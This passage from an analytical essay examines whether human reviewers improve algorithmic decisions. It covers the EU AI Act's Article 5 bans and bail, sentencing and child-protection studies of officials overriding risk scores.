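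A ban on facial recognition removes the need to enforce rules about when officers may search with it. Lobel reports that San Francisco, Oakland and Boston have all barred city departments from using the technology, but thinks such resistance has drawbacks that legal scholars have neglected. Maryland chose in 2024 to regulate police use instead. Hartzog and colleagues allow that its law may contain meaningful limits but say it still legitimizes the practice. They offer no evidence that Maryland's police would have stopped using facial recognition without the law, and Green's argument about oversight mandates has the same gap.

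They would also prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. The last ban would presumably not apply if a person took part in the decision, so even this list relies on human involvement in one case.

### What Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits

The European Union has put some refusals into law. Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since February 2, 2025, well ahead of the postponed duties on human oversight. In the 2024 text, it prohibits eight practices, most of them with conditions or exceptions:

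- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar harm;
- scoring people on their social behavior or personal traits, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
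- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions.

The exceptions to the last ban cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious offenses. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The ban covers only real-time identification. In Detroit, police compared a still from a store's security video with a database after the crime, and the Act treats that kind of search as high-risk but permissible.

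The ban on predicting crime is also narrower than it first appears. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act separately lists as high-risk, and therefore allows, tools that assess the risk of offending but don't rely solely on profiling. The scope of the ban, like that of Article 22 of the GDPR, depends heavily on the word "solely."

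### The record of officials without algorithms

If an algorithm is banned, or can't be justified under Green's plan, officials may go on deciding as before, and their record is often poor. Huq cites a study of asylum cases in which factors relevant to the case explained only about a third of the outcomes, and some research finds that judges do worse than a risk score would. A critic who lists seven flaws in a pretrial tool must therefore show that defendants would be better off without it. Several of those flaws also apply to judges, who can misjudge risk, learn from unrepresentative cases and fail to explain themselves.

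Wang and colleagues answer that agencies have alternatives to unaided discretion, such as simple published categories or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Categories can favor whichever groups lobby hardest, and Wang and colleagues admit that lotteries suit scarce benefits better than bail. They also accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm.

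Comparing the software with officials matters less for live facial recognition. No officer can recognize everyone in a crowd, so there is no human performance to compare it with, and critics object to the new power itself. The comparison matters more when police use the software to identify a suspect after a crime, because detectives without it may rely on eyewitnesses, who also misidentify people.

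### Three factual questions

Some of these disagreements are moral, such as how much surveillance a free society should tolerate. Much of the rest depends on three questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **Do reviewers improve outcomes?** Defenders of mandates who rely on accuracy need reviewers to correct more errors than they add. Green, Huq and Lobel all doubt that they do, but they draw different conclusions. Answering the question means comparing reviewers who have the algorithm with the algorithm alone, and also with officials who have no algorithm.
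2. **Do mandates reassure people and shift blame?** Green's claim that mandates do harm, and don't merely fall short, depends largely on the answer.
3. **Does prior justification do better?** Green's proposal depends on agencies, councils or regulators actually turning down tools that lack good evidence, as does the presumption that Wang and colleagues recommend. Approval could instead become routine, or the process could mainly delay the better decisions that Lobel wants governments to adopt.

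## Whether judges correct the errors of risk scores

Courts offer some of the best evidence on whether reviewers fix more errors than they add, because judges have used risk scores in many thousands of cases and court records show what defendants did after release. But the records have a large gap, and frequent overrides don't necessarily improve decisions.

### The arithmetic of overrides

When a decision has only two options, such as release or detention, overriding a wrong recommendation always fixes it and overriding a right one always spoils it. Suppose an algorithm errs in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer overrides a share *h* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct outputs. She fixes *h·e* of all cases and spoils *f*·(1 − *e*), so review makes decisions more accurate only if

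*h·e* > *f*·(1 − *e*).

If an algorithm makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who overrides 40 percent of the errors fixes 60. If she also overrides 10 percent of the 850 correct outputs, she adds 85 new errors, and the total rises from 150 to 175. If she overrides only 5 percent of the correct outputs, she adds 42 or 43, and the total falls to 132 or 133. She fixes the same number of errors either way, so the difference comes entirely from how many correct outputs she overrides.

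A more accurate algorithm is harder for a reviewer to improve on, because it leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. If an algorithm makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer improves the results only if she is more than 5.7 times as likely to override an error as a correct output. If it makes 50 errors, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer who overrides 40 percent of errors and 5 percent of correct outputs is eight times as likely, so she would improve the first algorithm's results but worsen the second's, where she would fix 20 errors and spoil 47 or 48 correct outputs. If an agency upgrades its software but doesn't change the review process, its reviewers may start making the results worse than the software's own.

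An auditor can't tell from the override rate alone whether a reviewer reduces or adds errors. Suppose an algorithm makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each override 100 of its outputs. The first overrides 80 errors and 20 correct outputs, which cuts the errors to 90. The second picks cases at random, overrides about 15 errors and 85 correct outputs, and raises the total to about 220.

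The formula counts every error equally, although jailing someone who would have come to court is a different kind of mistake from releasing someone who then hurts a person. Recommendations to detain can also count as wrong much more often than recommendations to release. If 100 defendants each have a 30 percent chance of missing court, about 70 of them will appear, so an algorithm that recommends detaining them all errs in about 70 cases. Judges would reduce the number of errors even by overriding those recommendations at random.

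### Outcomes that nobody observes

To apply the formula, researchers must know which recommendations were wrong, but they can find out only for defendants whom judges released. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether he would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome.

Judges see things that a risk score leaves out, so we can't assume that the people they jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. Suppose 100 defendants have the same score, and a judge releases 80 and jails 20 who had threatened witnesses. Of the 80 released, 12 get into trouble, or 15 percent. If we apply that rate to the 20 in jail, we would predict that three of them would have gotten into trouble if released, when the true number might be ten. The judge's well-chosen overrides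 would then look pointless.

Assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved can determine whether judges appear to do better than an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the algorithm that advised them. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, so the outcomes for the other 17 percent are unknown. If all of those jailed would have behaved well, 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but none did if all would have caused trouble.

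### Bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city

The study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, narrows that range considerably. It covers 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own tool and updated it several times using data on local defendants. The tool gives each defendant two scores from one to six, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a six for new arrest, about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall. Success is unusually easy to define in this setting because the law allowed judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or get arrested again, which the researchers together call misconduct.

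A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she disagrees with it about which defendants are risky. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

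The judge had jailed some of those low scorers, so their outcomes were missing. But people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, so other judges saw similar defendants, and many of those judges released nearly all the low scorers. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of low scorers released against the misconduct rate among those released. They then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release every low scorer to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate.

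At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. Ninety-five percent of the judges did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

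The researchers also estimated that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain than the 90 percent figure, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with six. Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, while the estimated rate if everyone had been released is 14.7 percent. If these figures are exactly right, the defendants the judges jailed posed less risk on average than those they released. But the second figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so the judges may still have jailed somewhat riskier people.

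The city's procedure gave judges little chance to learn from talking with defendants. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors were almost never present, and public defenders offered only perfunctory information. A defendant who had missed a court date because he was in the hospital might never have had a chance to explain. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges reading a file seldom predict better than a decent formula, but weaker evidence about judges who hear the defendant's side.

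### What distinguished the better judges

The judges who did well overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at the same points on the risk scale. Experience, gender, race, political affiliation and a law degree didn't predict performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and that was the only background trait with a statistically significant effect. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so luck doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

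Both groups treated the facts that the algorithm used, such as criminal records and pending charges, in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose files included an aggravating factor noted by court staff, although both of these factors predict misconduct.

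Unrelated cases also affected the weaker judges. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been charged with homicide or another violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed. Angelova and colleagues interpreted the drop as an overreaction to a vivid event, because it had disappeared by the fourth shift and misconduct among released defendants hardly changed.

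In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The better judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points less often, and more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. This complicates the comparison because supervision may itself prevent misconduct, so some of these judges may have been better at managing risk than at predicting it.

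A court can't easily limit overrides to the one judge in ten who beats the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. The researchers suggest teaching judges which additional facts matter and adding those facts to the algorithm. Adding them resembles Green's advice to repair a tool that needs many overrides.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

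The bail study compared the decisions of judges who saw a score with the score itself, so it doesn't show how they would have decided without one. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tested how seeing a score affects judges' decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. They describe the study as the first randomized trial of risk scores with real judges. The score was the PSA, and its developer, Arnold Ventures, paid for part of the research.

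Court staff calculated the PSA for every case. If the case number ended in an even digit, they gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation. Otherwise, the judge decided without it. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a person go free on a signed promise to return.

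The risk-score printout changed the judge's decisions very little. In the interim analysis of 1,891 cases, the judge granted signature bonds in 705 of the 948 cases with the printout and 705 of the 943 without it. The analysis found hints that the printout made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used the same trial to test whether the score made the judge more accurate. They compared two kinds of error in cases with and without the score: cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a signature bond for someone who got into trouble. Nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomization partly solves this problem. Both groups contain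 about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, so if the judge grants more of those people signature bonds in one group, she must be imposing needless bail on fewer. The researchers could therefore measure the difference between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either. They found no statistically significant difference in either kind of error.

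Comparing the judge with the score alone was harder, because no group of defendants had their cases decided by the score. The researchers knew what the score recommended in each case, but not how people the judge detained would have behaved if the score's recommendation to release them had been followed. They could therefore calculate only the highest and lowest possible error rates. Even so, they found that following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. They also tried Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the same facts, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

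Whether the judge did better than the risk score overall depends on how the two kinds of error are weighted. For new arrests of any kind, the judge did better if a needless bail order was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who was arrested again. Below that ratio the evidence was inconclusive, and it did not favor the score at any ratio the researchers tested. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported that for new violent crime, the judge did better even if a needless bail order counted for only about a third as much as a missed offense.

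These results cover about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial, all from one county. The analysis leaves out release conditions such as monitoring and drug testing. It also assumes that a score shown in one case didn't affect decisions in others. If the judge applied lessons from the printouts to cases without a printout, the trial would understate the score's influence.

If Dane County had let the PSA decide alone, more people would have faced needless bail, so a mandate that a human decide looks useful compared with full automation. But the judge would apparently have decided about equally well without the PSA, so the trial gives no reason to think the county gained anything by adopting it. Green's complaint is that mandates for human oversight make such tools seem worth having.

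### Felony sentencing in Virginia

Risk assessment has a longer record in sentencing, but success there is less clearly defined. Virginia's legislature voted in 1994 to abolish parole, which threatened to overwhelm the state's prisons. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, the state adopted risk assessment to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison and make room for violent offenders serving longer terms.

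Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the tool, but detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration in the state. In an earlier working paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. They attributed the disappointing results at least partly to judges' discretion.

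*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, notes that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race predicted the judges' departures from the recommendations. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer sentences, which may reflect bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations for diverting people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and incarceration lower, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. This is risky because judges chose whom to release, and the people they released may differ from those they imprisoned in ways the score doesn't capture.

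A judge who departs from a risk score in sentencing isn't necessarily making an error. Judges may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, and in *Loomis* the court required that other factors support the sentence. A judge may expect a young offender to reoffend but still give him a short sentence because she thinks a long one would be unjust. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. Researchers see what a judge decided but not what she predicted, and her decision can serve goals that the score doesn't measure. The override formula can't be clearly applied until someone defines a correct sentence.

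Judges may also lack the means to follow a recommendation to divert someone from prison. In *Judging Risk*, a survey published by the *California Law Review*, strong majorities of judges agreed that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account and reported that their area had too few alternatives to prison. Other judges distrusted the tool, including one who likened using it to visiting a psychic and paid it little attention.

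### Why the studies seem to disagree

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city performed worse than their algorithm, while the judge in Dane County imposed less needless bail than following the PSA would have led to. The wider literature is also mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7 percent, or detention by up to 41.9 percent, compared with bail judges. But Rambachan, working with the same data, found a definite benefit only from replacing judges' decisions where they made systematic mistakes. Whether replacing all their decisions helped depended on assumptions about the court's goals.

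Part of the conflict arises because researchers compare judges with different versions of an algorithm. A risk score ranks people, and a separate rule sets the cutoff above which the court should detain them or demand bail. A tool can rank people better than a judge and still give worse recommendations because its cutoff is too strict. In this invented court, 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released:

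| Who decides | Detained | Detained needlessly | Released, then misconduct | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score, with its own cutoff | 350 | 220 | 120 | 340 |
| The judge | 250 | 165 | 165 | 330 |
| The score, detaining as many as the judge | 250 | 145 | 145 | 290 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the score's official recommendations, which is the type of comparison Ben-Michael and colleagues made. But Angelova and colleagues compared judges and scores at the same number of detentions, and on that comparison the score does much better than she does. Both findings would be true of the same judge in the same court.

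The real figures fit this explanation reasonably well. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended release for about 84 percent of defendants and the judges released 83 percent, so the comparison mainly tested which ranked defendants better. In the Dane County cases without a printout, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25 percent. A more lenient local table might have closed the gap, although this judge may also have ranked defendants better than the PSA did.

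Differences in information and design probably also matter. The Dane County judge sometimes heard from both sides' lawyers, while judges in the other city mostly worked from a report. The city had fitted its tool to local defendants, whereas the PSA's developers built it from cases in hundreds of jurisdictions. No tool of this type is very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. In 100 pairs of defendants, each with one who committed misconduct and one who did not, these tools would give the first a higher score in roughly 64 to 73 pairs, compared with 50 by guessing. A well-informed judge therefore has considerable room to do better, but most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the tool.

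Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely on them too much. Their review isn't exhaustive, and nearly all the research is American. However, Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Still, automation bias seems to be a smaller problem among these judges than critics of human review often assume.

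That weakens one part of Green's case but supports his argument that people override algorithms at the wrong times. The mid-Atlantic study is the strongest evidence for this argument. But his description of American judges as typically overriding scores to detain people doesn't fit either court well. When the Dane County judge saw the PSA's recommendation and rejected it, she was more lenient in 162 cases and harsher in 70. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode the score to be harsher in about 10 percent of all cases and to be more lenient in about 8 percent.

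## Whether child protection workers correct the errors of risk scores

Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than the algorithm they overrode. Child protection offices in several American counties use similar scores, and the results there are more favorable to human reviewers. They include the strongest field evidence against a general claim that human review fails, though much of that evidence does not address whether reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes.

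### From a hotline call to an investigation

A teacher, doctor or neighbor calls a hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect. Staff then either "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out, in which case the family may never learn that anyone called. The investigator can close the matter, arrange services or, in extreme cases, seek to place the child in foster care.

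Child protection workers can't always choose whether to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse as the state defines it (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, 2026). Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which mainly concern neglect. They read the allegation, look up the family's records and, since August 2016, run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20.

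The score condenses records that screeners could already look up, such as earlier child welfare cases, arrests and use of public benefits. Colorado's versions of the tool don't use the new allegation, so a child with no history gets a low score even if the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which staff are legally required to investigate. A child whose family has a long record gets a high score even if the new complaint doesn't amount to abuse or neglect. In both cases the software is working as designed, and the worker has to take the allegation into account.

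### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In the Allegheny tool's first year and a half, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros where a family did have a record, so some of the scores that screeners saw were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether the errors had misled staff.

The tool then predicted two outcomes for each child, removal from home and another report to the hotline, and displayed the highest score for any child in the case. A removal score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, although staff could still screen out the report if a supervisor agreed.

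Staff investigated 66 percent of all reports with that label, but only 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. They did better when the fault made a score too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators later accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, but only 15 percent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had picked out families with real problems. Staff showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high, unless it was in the top range.

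Green acknowledged this study as contrary evidence, and it shows that experienced staff don't simply follow a score. It is weaker evidence that they reduced the total number of errors, because they still investigated most of the families with a mistaken label and overrode many correct labels. By the arithmetic used for judges, those overrides would have corrected more labels than they made wrong only if about two in five were mistaken to begin with. But that calculation treats the corrected score as the right answer, and it isn't, because screeners also have to consider the allegation.

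Catching a malfunction is also easier than catching the errors of a formula that is working as designed. A screener who opened the family's file could see the earlier cases that the software had counted as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result, as was the workers' having learned the job without a score. They say workers hired later might be less able to catch such errors.

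### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026) provide the best evidence in *Better Together?*. They ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning, discussed the new reports and reached a unanimous decision on each. For a randomly chosen set of households, the team could look up a score predicting whether authorities would remove the child within two years. For the other households, the screen showed no score. Teams did not have to look at the score, but meeting notes show that they consulted it in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

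Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to test whether children were safer, because an agency's own records partly reflect its decisions. They counted visits starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. They had specified six kinds of visit in advance as signs of possible maltreatment. The categories overlap, so one visit can count in several rows.

| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Estimated change with access | p-value |
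|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 54.3 | −6.9 | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −3.4 | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if access to the score had no effect. All six estimates point in the same direction, and injury admissions fell by 21 percent, but none of the six has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. An index combining the six measures fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically significant (p = 0.046). For comparison, children placed in foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. The share of children with extremely high index values fell from about 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent. Grimon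 and Mills had planned neither this last test nor the exact method of combining the six measures in advance.

These results are more modest than those in earlier versions. In August 2025, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) still reported a 29 percent fall in injury admissions and said that the score had helped disadvantaged groups most. In the current version, the estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and family income still shrink by half or more, but the changes are not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills traced an earlier, highly significant result to an error in how a statistics program had compared the groups.

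The score also seemed to reduce needless investigations of Black children. Teams without the score were far more likely to investigate Black children with low predicted risk than other children with similar risk. This gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics developed the tool. The center also supplied the scores and the random assignments. The study belongs to a research program that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, but neither of them wrote the paper. Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance, and the developers had no access to the hospital records, so these ties are less likely to have shaped the main result. A replication by researchers without these ties would still be very valuable.

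### How the score may have helped

Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the tool, and the share of investigations that involved high-scoring children hardly changed. So the obvious explanation, that teams started investigating the children with the highest scores, is wrong.

Access to the score changed which children teams chose to investigate among those with the same score. Children screened out by teams with access had less harm afterward, although this difference is only marginally significant. Since nobody investigated these children, Grimon and Mills attribute the difference to better selection. Investigators were also about five percentage points more likely, from a base of 6 percent, to find an injury on a child if the team that screened the child in had the score. Investigators didn't normally see the score, so it probably didn't prompt them to look harder.

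The teams' notes hint at how this happened. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody, and for children with longer records they more often used words such as "new," "prior" and "immediate." Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or talked for at least 15 minutes. But the changes in wording were small, and the researchers can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well.

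### Better decisions and corrected errors

Suppose a team sees a score of 17, reads the file more carefully because of it, and notices that the child's father, who used to be violent, moved back in last week. The team investigates and prevents an injury. The score improved the decision, but nobody corrected an error in the score, which was a reasonable summary of the family's past.

The Colorado trial compared workers who had a score with workers who didn't. An agency can use that comparison to decide whether to adopt the tool. The case for a human oversight mandate depends on a different comparison, between workers who have the score and the score alone. If workers do better with the score but add nothing to its accuracy, an agency that cared only about accuracy would use the score without them. In the invented fraud trial, investigators did better with the score than without it, but worse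 than the score alone.

Colorado law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score, so no group of families had their cases decided by the score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened to the families whose teams saw no score if the 30 percent with the highest scores had been investigated instead. Where the team's decision matched this rule, they used the child's actual outcome. Where the team had investigated a family outside the top 30 percent, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favors the algorithm. Where the team had not investigated a family in the top 30 percent, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

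Even with that favorable assumption, the rule did slightly worse than workers with the score, unless an investigation does an implausible amount of good. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the paper's figures on children's health don't fully support its statement that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. But because the assumption favors the algorithm, a rough tie does suggest that workers contribute something.

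A second comparison also suggests that teams using the tool became better at recognizing which of the highest-scoring children could safely be left alone. Without the tool, children who scored 20 but whom teams screened out later suffered much more harm than average, so a rule requiring an investigation at that score might have protected them. With the tool, the children screened out at that score suffered only slightly more harm than average.

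The clearest sign that workers correct the algorithm is in who gets investigated. Following the rule would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own, and the researchers found no sign that this would have reduced harm to those children more than workers with the score did.

### Results from other counties

In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, supervisors saw a score at a later stage, when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized access to the score across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw it placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, while little changed for lower-risk children. Fewer children were the subject of another maltreatment report, and the researchers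 found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

This is a second randomized trial in which officials with a score appear to do better than officials without one, but repeat reports are a less convincing measure than hospital visits. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a neighbor or teacher might report, so more removals could directly account for part of the drop in repeat reports. Allegheny County dropped repeat reports from its own model because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). In Colorado, hospital visits fell but repeat reports didn't fall detectably.

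In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western county where, for technical reasons, teams that met in the morning could see a risk score and teams that met in the afternoon could not. Teams with the score investigated fewer low- and medium-risk reports, by about nine percentage points in the most fully adjusted model, but didn't investigate more high-risk ones. The effects were concentrated in the first months and then faded, even as workers consulted the score more often. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers may have learned from the tool or stopped taking it seriously, or that its predictions may have become less accurate.

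The study has about 130,000 observations, but its main regressions on screening use only 6,845. Because the timestamps were unreliable, the researchers couldn't tell morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period, including before the tool arrived, so they couldn't properly check whether the two kinds of team had always behaved differently. The results also conflict, with use of the tool associated with fewer repeat reports over two years in one analysis and more in another.

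They conclude that following the score would have produced better results than the staff did. They judged the score and the staff by how well each predicted a child's removal from home, which is what the developers trained the model to predict. But a screener's job is to decide whether the current allegation calls for a visit.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, about 207 reports, some of which had a risk score. Workers noticed very high and very low scores but tended to ignore those in between. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said it gave too much weight to old records or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

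Those objections are reasonable, since the tool does leave out context. But workers who dismiss any score they disagree with will dismiss correct scores along with incorrect ones. This behavior isn't automation bias, but it doesn't necessarily correct the tool's errors.

### Removal from home and the surveillance of poor families

All these tools predict, in whole or in part, whether authorities will remove a child, and critics object that this means predicting the agency's behavior as much as the parents'. If investigators have been too quick to take children from poor families, a model built on their decisions will give similar families high scores. The data can add to the problem, because a mother who sought public benefits or drug treatment may have records in county databases that a richer mother who paid for private help does not.

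StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* cites a United Nations report that more than 75 percent of American children in foster care were removed from their homes because of alleged neglect. The report says many of these allegations stem from poverty, such as unstable housing or a lack of food or medical care. Washington (2026), in *Calculated Risks*, argues that predictive models draw on racially stratified data and operate in a system already shaped by surveillance. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) reports related concerns among members of affected communities, who distrust opaque tools and worry about how they affect workers' decisions.

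Developers chose removal because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's files. In Colorado, higher scores were also associated with more harm in hospital records, so the model predicted more than the agency's habits. But hospital records don't capture the fear that an investigator's visit can cause, and an avoidable emergency visit for asthma may reflect bad housing instead of bad parenting.

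The choice of measure matters most when researchers use removal to decide who was right. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Screeners had been 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than those about white children, and the tool reduced that gap by about three points. It also cut the racial gap in removals within three months by nearly half. They conclude that decisions improved for both groups because errors fell, but they define an error by whether a removal followed. Under that definition, investigating a family that lost a child mainly because it was poor would count as a correct decision.

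The narrower racial gap doesn't depend on that definition, but it provides little evidence about overrides, because the change was concentrated among high-risk reports, for which the county's software recommends an investigation by default. That default, which constrained screeners' discretion, may have done more to reduce the gap than screeners' corrections of the tool. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who lead the research program behind the Colorado trial, coauthored this study.

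These objections bear on Green's argument about perfect review. If the system already investigates too many poor families, a team that uses the score well will still choose among those families, and its good results could make the system harder to challenge. Pressure to adopt such tools is growing. A federal issue brief promoted them in 2026, according to Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

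### Why the results differ from those in courts

The results for child protection and for courts differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The mid-Atlantic study compared judges with their algorithm, while the Colorado trial's main result compares workers with and without a score. The court study most like the Colorado trial is the Dane County trial, in which seeing a score made no detectable difference to one judge's accuracy, whereas the Colorado score seems to have helped a group of child protection workers.

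Differences in the available information probably explain some of this. Workers in Colorado always had the new allegation and knew that the formula left it out. The mid-Atlantic judges mostly decided from a written report, and the weaker judges gave weight to details in it that didn't predict misconduct. Extra information helps only if it is relevant and the reviewer can recognize that.

The teams' task also differed from that of bail judges, who received a recommendation and could accept or override it. The Colorado tool gave a score but no recommendation, so a team could treat the score as a reason to look harder without having to accept or reject it. Because the agency could visit only some families, the useful question was which ones a visit would help. A high-scoring child whom an investigator saw last month may gain little from another visit.

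Group discussion may have helped too, since a worker who wants to dismiss a score has to persuade several colleagues. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams used the tool more fairly, but couldn't establish that larger teams protected children better. The Douglas County workers also met in teams and had a similar tool, but the tool rarely changed their minds, so neither teamwork nor this kind of tool guarantees a good result.

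### Green's presumption after the trials

The Colorado and Northampton trials tested officials and an algorithm together, which is nearly what Green would require. They are better evidence than the laboratory experiments he describes, because the workers were deciding about real children under real time pressure. Few, if any, kinds of evidence would be more useful to an agency that had to justify its tool.

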